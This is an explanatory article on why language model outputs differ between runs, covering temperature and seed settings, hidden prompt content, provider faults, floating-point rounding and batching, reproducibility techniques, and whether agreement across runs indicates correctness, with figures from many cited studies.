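Anthropic used to accept any temperature from 0 to 1. According to Anthropic, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 return an error for any temperature other than 1.0. They also reject any top-p threshold below 0.99 and every value of top-k, a setting that limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) confirm that changing these settings from their defaults causes an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. In August 2026 the company removed all three settings from its Python library, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers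 to leave them out. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal test used a temperature of zero, so nobody could now repeat it on these Claude models.

The rules are less uniform at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) notes that GPT-5 did not let users set a temperature. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A developer has to check the rules for each model.

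A developer who gets an error knows that the setting had no effect. But OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, states that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who sets the temperature to zero there gets an ordinary reply and could easily conclude that random choice is off.

Many of these models still have a setting called effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists five for that model, from low to max. Effort can change an answer considerably, but it doesn't replace temperature, because it doesn't control how evenly the random choice is spread.

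A model whose training has produced wide gaps between scores will give much the same answer on every run, even at a fixed temperature of 1, because the formula depends on those gaps as well as on the temperature.

### What a seed promises

Some APIs let the programmer supply a seed, a number that starts the software's random-number generator. The generator follows a fixed procedure, so the same seed gives the same series of numbers. If the model's probabilities are also the same, the software will pick the same tokens.

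Providers don't guarantee that fixing the seed, the number that sets the random choice of words, will produce identical answers. OpenAI describes its seed as a "best effort" and says that determinism is not guaranteed. Its responses include a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of its servers, which may change a few times a year. OpenAI says that outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also offers a seed, is more cautious and says that some variation is still "not uncommon" when seed and fingerprint match. It adds that requests allowing longer answers are generally less repeatable, which fits the fact that each additional word is another chance for two answers to diverge. LangChain, a programming library, also describes the seed for Google's models as best-effort in its documentation, and says that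 the seed is random unless the programmer fixes it.

The seed setting may also be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface. The user found no seed setting in the newer interface, which OpenAI recommends for new projects.

Even a seed that worked perfectly would only repeat one draw, whether or not the answer was right. If the lawyer's seed produced "seller", then every time she asked, she would read that the seller should win, although most other seeds would have produced "buyer". Fixing the seed helps a programmer reproduce a fault, but it prevents anyone from seeing how much the answer varies.

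### Text the user does not see

The user's question is often a small part of the model's input. The surrounding software adds a system prompt (instructions the user usually doesn't see) and may also add the date, earlier messages, stored notes about the user and web search results. All of this text affects the token scores. When the top tokens have nearly equal scores, a small shift can change which one ranks highest.

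Cooper and colleagues found that a different date in the prompt was enough to change a model's output. They were testing, with greedy decoding, whether models produced identical output on different graphics processors. The template for one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, puts the current date into the system prompt, so when a set of tests ran past midnight, runs that should have had identical input received different dates. Outputs then diverged on up to 37.60% of prompts, where otherwise none would have. The prompts were mainly maths and science problems, to which the date was irrelevant.

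That percentage is the highest the researchers observed, and it counts any difference in the text, so fewer of the final answers will have changed. The effect still matters to anyone who compares Monday's answer with Tuesday's. Cooper and colleagues note that it can be mistaken for a hardware problem, and they held the date constant in all the experiments they reported. Some software also gives the model the time. Since October 2026, developers who build on OpenAI's Agents API have been able to turn on an experimental feature that periodically reminds the model of the current time (OpenAI, 2026).

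A longer system prompt can have a far larger effect. Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to write tests in Alloy, a language for stating precisely what a system must and must not allow. Each test was an example that should satisfy or break a rule such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The request stayed the same, but the researchers varied the number of worked examples in the system prompt:

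| Worked examples in the system prompt | Valid tests, of 258 |
|---|---|
| Several | 247 (96%) |
| One | 205 (79%) |
| None | 118 (46%) |

Most of the difference came from syntax errors. Cunha and Macedo suggest that GPT-5 had seen few tests of this kind in training, which would make the examples unusually useful. The system prompt would probably matter less for a question about a familiar subject.

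Smaller edits can still have a measurable effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep text short, which the company added in April 2026 to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic had seen no harm in weeks of internal testing, but it later ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. It removed the instruction after four days.

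The conversation history can also change without the user seeing it. From late March to 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the input on every turn after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Some deletions are deliberate. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops the first model's reasoning, which the second cannot read, and continues. Software may also replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary to save space.

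Starting a new session clears the conversation history but not necessarily stored memory. If an app keeps notes about its users, it may attach different notes to the same question from the lawyer and her colleague. The notes can also change between sessions. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a trial feature for developers that reads an AI agent's stored memory and past sessions and produces a reorganised version of the memory, with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. Search results also change as new pages appear and as providers alter the search tool. The same month, Anthropic's search tool began returning fuller data from US company filings, so the model could have received different evidence for the same question about a company's accounts before and after the change.

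The user's own words may also have changed slightly. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models did worse on maths questions when only the numbers were changed, and other work on the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Retyping a question from memory is therefore not a rerun. If the answer changes, the cause may be the new wording, the random choice of words, or both.

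### Different systems under the same name

A model's name does not always identify one fixed system. It may be an alias, such as "gpt-5.6", which OpenAI says sends requests to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A provider could later point an alias at a different model. Developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 can also choose to have another model answer requests that its safety filters decline, and people using their apps might not know that a different model had answered.

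Default settings change too. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The models' names stayed the same throughout. Upgrading to a new model can also change the default effort. A request that doesn't specify effort runs at high on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5.

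Faults are harder to recognise than announced changes. The September 2025 postmortem describes three that overlapped in August and early September. In the first, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and these gave worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

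The share of requests that were misrouted also depended on how people reached the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If the first message in a conversation went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A user who doubted an answer and asked Claude to check it would therefore probably have received the second opinion from the same badly configured server.

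The other two faults affected the choice of tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and obvious syntax errors in code. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. This fault depended on irrelevant details, such as which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to ensure that token is always chosen.

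Of these two, the dropped token is potentially worse for a reader because it is harder to notice than a Thai word in a legal memo. If the software dropped "buyer" in the contract example, it would almost always pick "seller", and the model would then write an orderly argument for the seller. Anthropic does not report a case like this, and a user would find one very difficult to identify.

The company says it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load, and that these problems were purely faults. Finding them took weeks, partly because the complaints looked like random, inconsistent decline. Someone with a single odd answer has even less evidence and usually can't tell whether it came from chance, a different input or a fault.

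### How much answers vary in practice

Pinhanez and colleagues measured how much the answers of a set of openly available models varied by asking each question ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten, whether or not that letter was right. The table shows the share of questions on which four of the models were consistent. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

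| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Temperature mattered a great deal for the small models and much less for the large ones. This would follow from the formula if the large models had wider gaps between their scores, but Pinhanez and colleagues did not measure the gaps. The extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions also had an influence. A version of Llama 3 8B without it was consistent on 53% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on only 11% at 1.0.

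Nine out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that chose its favourite letter 80% of the time would meet it on only 38% of such questions, so failing it does not mean that the model was guessing. In most of the experiments, the software also stopped the answer after three tokens, which was enough to give a letter but left no room to reason first. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a reasoning model, whose runs can diverge over thousands of tokens, would reach different conclusions.

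Overall scores were much steadier than individual answers. At a temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek LLM 7B was consistent on only a third of the questions, yet its accuracy averaged 46.5% over the ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Similarly, someone answering 1,000 true-or-false questions by coin toss would score between 47% and 53% about 19 times out of 20, even though each answer was random. A steady benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model will answer a particular question the same way twice.

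Cunha and Macedo saw a milder version of this with GPT-5. They gave it the Alloy task three times, using the system prompt with several examples. In each run, it wrote 258 tests, six for each of 43 rules. The three runs produced 11, 7 and 12 invalid tests, so the success rate stayed close to 96%. The tests could differ from run to run, and the number of valid tests differed for 10 of the 43 rules.

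Some mistakes did not vary between runs. All three times, GPT-5 misread the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues", taking "colleagues" to mean all other professors when it meant professors who teach a course together. Many of the researchers' students had made the same mistake.

Three runs are too few to establish how much GPT-5 varies, and the task allowed many correct answers, since different tests can be valid for the same rule. A contract dispute, by contrast, has to be decided for one party or the other. In this experiment, random variation changed the success rate by about two percentage points, while removing the examples from the system prompt lowered it by 50 points. A team that ran the task several times with one prompt would have found GPT-5 reliable, but could have been badly wrong about how it would perform in an application with a different prompt.

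## Why answers differ even when random choice is switched off

Even with greedy decoding, which removes random choice, the same input often produces different text because the model's scores for possible next words can change slightly between runs. These scores come from long sums, and computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other people are using the model.

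### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the last 3.4. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. In it, 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

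(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 1e20, so it is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The article also reports a test in which the same eight numbers, which should total exactly zero, were added in 10,000 random orders. The test gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

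Language models usually work with much less precise numbers. Many run in BF16, a format that saves memory and time by using 16 bits per number but keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change the result in this format, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their total of 0.0043 is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding it to 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, gives the same result in both orders.

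### What changes the order

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes from run to run. Most models run on GPUs, chips that divide a long sum among many small processors. The common explanation is that the processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel work.

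Thinking Machines quotes their description and argues that it misses the main cause. The article's first evidence is a program that repeatedly multiplies the same two large matrices on a GPU. Although the processors work in parallel, all 1,000 repetitions match the first result to the last bit. Chips can add results in the order they arrive, but the calculations a language model uses to produce text typically avoid this, because programmers have found other methods that are about as fast.

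The article's own explanation for the differences is that server load changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every processor occupied, so each processor can complete whole sums. With a small batch, some processors would otherwise sit idle, so the software may split each long sum into parts and add the subtotals at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

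A lawyer who sends the same question at a quiet hour and again at a busy hour can therefore get slightly different token scores. No information from other people's questions leaks into hers. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would give her the same answer, but she can't control what other people send.

Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model. The researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

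Both continuations are true, so the first difference was harmless. But only eight texts took the rarer one, so at least 72 of the 80 versions came from the other 992 texts, which must have diverged from one another later. When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

This is strong evidence that load caused the variation on their server. Answers from a commercial service may also vary for other reasons, particularly if it runs one model on several types of chip. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three generations of NVIDIA GPU with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips. On a single type of chip, up to 25% of comparisons between repeated runs found a difference, which they attribute purely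 to changes in the batches. They calculated the two percentages differently, but changing the chip generally had a larger effect than changing the batch.

The disagreement matters in practice because variation would be hard to avoid on parallel hardware if it came from processors finishing in random order. Differences caused by batch size or the choice of chip are easier to remove, because engineers can keep the additions in the same order.

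### When a small change flips a token

A small change in the scores affects greedy decoding only if it changes which token ranks first. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software chose "know". In the other, "have" ranked first, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

Cooper and colleagues measured how often such near-ties occur in 2.6 million tokens. At about 1% of positions, the top two scores were within 0.1, so the first token was at most about 1.1 times as likely as the second. A 500-token answer would contain about five such positions. Moving to a different chip typically changed the gap by about 0.06 in BF16, enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens at many of these positions.

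Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding matters most for tokens with mid-range probabilities. They ran ten questions 50 times each, alongside other randomly chosen questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities hardly changed. Most of the noticeable changes were in tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9.

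The pattern comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Rounding changed the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With only two possible tokens, widening the gap between their scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues found similar effects in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that some models' answers vary more than others' because their top tokens are more often nearly tied or because their answers are longer.

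The same changes occur at temperatures above zero, where they alter the probabilities from which the software draws. This is one reason a fixed seed, which repeats the random numbers but not the probabilities, may not reproduce an answer.

Studies differ on whether larger batches make the problem worse. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch and kept the chip the same, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of chips at each batch size.

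### How much accuracy changes

Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (three sizes). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points, on 30 competition problems (AIME 2024) and on 500 maths problems (MATH500).

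| Model | 30 problems, BF16 | 500 problems, BF16 | 30 problems, FP32 | 500 problems, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.13 |

The often-repeated finding that accuracy can vary by 9% comes from the first figure. That figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. But each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can change the score a lot. On the 500 problems, the same model produced different text for 99.6% of them, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point.

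A researcher who reports a single greedy run on a small test could therefore mistake the effect of a hardware change for an improvement in the model. Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging several runs with random choice switched on and reporting the spread, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

### Ways to make output identical

Batch-invariant computation, which made the Feynman texts identical, adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. It is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines' speed test, a server with one GPU produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with ordinary software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

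Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that this approach reduced output per second by 24% to 36% in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. It also slowed responses for users who didn't need identical output. With 11 requests in progress, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required identical output, the whole batch had to use the slower method and the rate fell to 415.

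Higher precision makes the rounding errors much smaller, although the order of the additions can still change. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores most of the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Higher precision makes flipped tokens rare but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk of flipping is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding errors. In their tests across three types of chip, LayerCast still gave different text on up to 0.51% of problems.

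LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, checks each token it generates before showing it to the user. It first generates tokens in the ordinary fast way. It then reprocesses them in blocks of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and compares the results. If a token doesn't match, the software keeps everything before it, replaces it with the token from the check and continues from there.

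Only requests that require identical output need the extra work. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the normal rate. More than half of requests needed no corrections, and when every request required identical output, the software redid 11% of its tokens on the worst workload. The tests used one small model, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the method guarantees matching output only on the same type of GPU.

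Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition across chips by making it depend only on the dimensions of the calculation. It also avoids the specialised circuits whose rounding differs between generations of GPU. They tested it on 12 combinations of model and test. On 11 of them, every text was identical on all three chips. On the twelfth, one problem produced different text but the same final answer. They traced the difference to the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. ReproFuse does not yet fix the order of addition in that step. The system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

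Output can be identical even without greedy decoding. Gond and colleagues describe a procedure in SGLang that derives its random numbers from the seed in a fixed way, so the same scores and seed always lead to the same token. Once the arithmetic is also fixed, even a run at a temperature of 1 can be repeated exactly. But only whoever runs the server can switch these methods on, not a person using a chat app. Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead may be why operators have mostly reserved reproducible output for debugging and verification.

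### What identical output gives an auditor

Cooper and colleagues argue that organisations in regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and law need to be able to reproduce exactly what a model wrote when an auditor asks. Suppose a bank used a model's assessment when it refused a loan, and a regulator asks about the decision a year later. If the bank has kept the model, software, settings and full input, an auditor can run the request again. A matching text is good evidence that the model produced the assessment on file and that nobody edited it afterwards.

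The auditor can also change one fact, such as the applicant's age, and see whether the answer changes. If the same input always gives the same output, any difference must come from the new fact. Otherwise, the auditor has to run both versions many times to separate the effect of age from ordinary variation. The bank must also keep the hidden parts of the input, since even a different date in the system prompt can change the output.

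Making answers repeatable does not make them correct. With ReproFuse, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 87.2% of the 500 maths problems and produced the same text on all three chips, so it got the same 64 problems wrong in the same words on each chip. The model had the same score with LayerCast.

Fixing the order of the additions also doesn't help the model choose the correct token when scores are close. In the one case where ReproFuse's texts differed, two tokens had exactly equal scores on one chip. The software broke the tie by taking the token with the lower number in the model's vocabulary list, which is unrelated to whether the token is correct. An auditor who replays an answer learns what the model produced, but still has to check the applicant's income against a payslip.

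### Unstable answers to legal questions

The contract dispute in which a lawyer and her colleague got opposite answers was modelled on an early 2025 test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, so each case had a serious argument on both sides. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, three for the facts and one for each party's best arguments, and changed the names so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it.

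The researchers put each question to three models 20 times at a temperature of zero, and also fixed the seed for GPT-4o. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

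The chance that a second attempt will reverse the first is lower than the figure in the middle column, because GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer nearly every time on many of the unstable questions. If a model's answer favours the buyer in 19 runs out of 20, two runs will give different answers only about 10% of the time. The models were also mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24, though that is about twice as many as chance alone would produce.

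A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model gave opposite conclusions, and found no unsound legal analysis in them. The paired answers gave different weight to the arguments or interests. In a commercial speech dispute, for instance, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied. A lawyer who read only one of these answers could have checked its reasoning carefully and found nothing to correct.

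Claude was far more stable than GPT-4o but agreed with the courts about as often, so its greater stability was not evidence of better legal judgment. Agreement with the courts is a weak measure of legal judgment here, because the judges had disagreed with each other and the models saw only short summaries.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish why the answers varied, because the companies do not disclose how their servers work. They suggested that the order in which numbers are added, differences between chips and changing server load might be responsible. The models wrote long analyses before choosing a party, so there were many points at which a different token could change the outcome.

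The models they tested are now old, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. More recent studies suggest that newer models can be very consistent when a question has a settled answer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, asked GPT-5 which of two states' laws should govern damages after a car accident. They ran eight versions of the case 25 times each at a temperature of 1. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges in an earlier experiment did so 52% of the time.

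However, that experiment's designers wrote the case to have a correct answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which judges had disagreed. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Their result shows that a model's conclusions can stay the same despite random choice when the law clearly favors one side, but it leaves open how GPT-5 would behave on a close case.

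Models released since then still vary on some judgments. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models classify material such as possibly toxic text, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers chose items on which the models were likely to be uncertain. On average, each model changed 2% to 9% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the request, added a random string of characters or reversed the order of two arguments.

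*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test to everyday legal work. The researchers gave models a contract and a statement about it, and asked whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the matter. They sent each of 30 such questions 12 times in identical form. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer all 12 times on 24 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on all 30. On five of the 30, Gemini gave the same wrong answer every time.

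## What agreement between runs says about correctness

Agreement between runs, which research papers often call self-consistency, is the share of runs that give the most common answer. It is good evidence of correctness if a model's errors change from run to run, but poor evidence if it repeats them. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash got five contract questions wrong every time, so a lawyer who reran one of them would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

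### Majority voting

Researchers first used repeated runs to get better answers, not to judge how far to trust them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, ran each question 40 times with random choice switched on, ignored the differences in reasoning and kept the most common final answer. On arithmetic problems this beat a single greedy run for all four models they tested. If run *k* gives the answer *a*ₖ, the vote selects

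*â* = arg maxₐ Σₖ 1(*a*ₖ = *a*)

where 1(*a*ₖ = *a*) counts as 1 if run *k* gave the answer *a* and as 0 otherwise.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why choosing the most common answer across runs should work. A hard problem often has several valid lines of reasoning that reach the right answer, while faulty lines tend to lead to different wrong answers. The right answer can therefore be the most common one even if it appears in fewer than half of the runs.

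The benefit depends on that scatter. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, such as which party should win. One model's errors are independent from run to run, while the other always gets the same 30% of questions wrong.

| | Independent errors | Same errors every time |
|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five runs is right | 84% | 70% |
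| All five runs agree | 17% of questions | 100% of questions |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 99% | 70% |

The 84% is the chance that at least three of five runs are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837. With the second model, all five runs agree on every error, so running it five times costs five times as much as running it once and doesn't improve accuracy. Real models make both kinds of error. The two models here would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, so a user can't tell from the score which kind to expect.

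Voting can also make an answer worse, because it favours whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of runs and the same wrong one on the other 60%, a majority vote over five runs is right only 32% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how common this is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models answered every question 64 times. Voting over 64 runs was less likely to be right than a single run on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B.

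Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Bahuguna counted even tiny drops in accuracy as losses, and a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points. Voting therefore helped a little for someone who needed good results across the whole set, but it reduced the chance of a right answer on most individual questions.

Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to vote. The rule accepted the most common answer from eight runs if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 runs. With Qwen, this was almost exactly as accurate as always voting over 64 runs (36.8%) and needed 37% fewer runs. However, the rule did not identify the questions on which voting did harm.

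### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. In free text, a simple comparison would treat "30 days" and "within thirty days of judgment" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. The software generates several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the calculation is

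*H* = −Σ *p*ᵍ log₂ *p*ᵍ

where *p*ᵍ is the share of answers in group *g* and the sum runs over all the groups. If ten runs on an appeal deadline give 30 days six times and 60 days four times, *H* is 0.97. With nine against one it falls to 0.47. If all ten runs give the same deadline, *H* is zero, whether that deadline is right or wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run could easily produce a different one. They say these are only some of the false statements that models make. That limit is easy to overlook when recommending the method. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy and suggests using the method as a safety gate in clinical work. A clinic that relied on this gate alone would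 miss any error that the model made every time.

### Repeated errors

A repeated error is a wrong answer that a model gives on all or nearly all runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as repeated only if the model's greedy answer and 15 more answers generated at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing. They tested whether existing methods could distinguish these errors from correct answers to trivia and school science questions.

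The detection score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46 for repeated errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for varied errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones.

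This failure follows almost directly from the definition. A repeated error shows no spread, while some right answers show a little, so those right answers tend to look more suspect under this method. Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors in nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of mistakes as the models improved.

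Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause. They suggest that the training text may contain common misconceptions or that later training may introduce a bias. Either would affect every run, since all runs use the same trained model.

### How often high agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness on difficult questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and on competition maths problems. They submitted each question 50 times, which produced 265,000 answers.

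Ding reports rank correlations between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 on the maths questions. When about half the answers are right, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a detection score of roughly 0.6, only slightly better than chance.

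GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the lowest correlation between agreement and correctness. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its runs gave the same answer. The majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all the science questions, so high agreement made almost no difference. Runs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less (82% on average, against 89%), but its answers were right slightly more often.

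These figures have several weaknesses. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with recorded versions, on 48 science questions with 20 runs each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, and both models were right 48% of the time. A minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which would make some correct, unanimous answers count as errors.

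Another of Ding's tests suggests that plain reruns overstate how stable a model's answers are. When Ding shuffled the four options, the mini model's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. GPT-4.1 kept its answer for 56%. Some of the agreement between plain reruns evidently came from an option's position in the list, which reruns can't reveal because they keep the options in the same order.

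Ding also ran three Claude models ten times on each of 48 science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct more often.

Newer models do better on questions closer to ordinary professional work. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on exam questions for financial analysts and on calculations from financial tables. They compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, for example with the options reordered or the text translated, which is a broader test than agreement between reruns. Of the highly consistent answers, 6% were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest.

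Inconsistency was a useful warning, but 60% of all the errors were in the consistent group because it contained about 90% of the cases.

The table compares how often each model was wrong overall with how often it was wrong when agreement was high.

| Model and questions | Wrong overall | Wrong when agreement was high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, science | 69% | 71% | Bahuguna |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 63% | 48% | Bahuguna |
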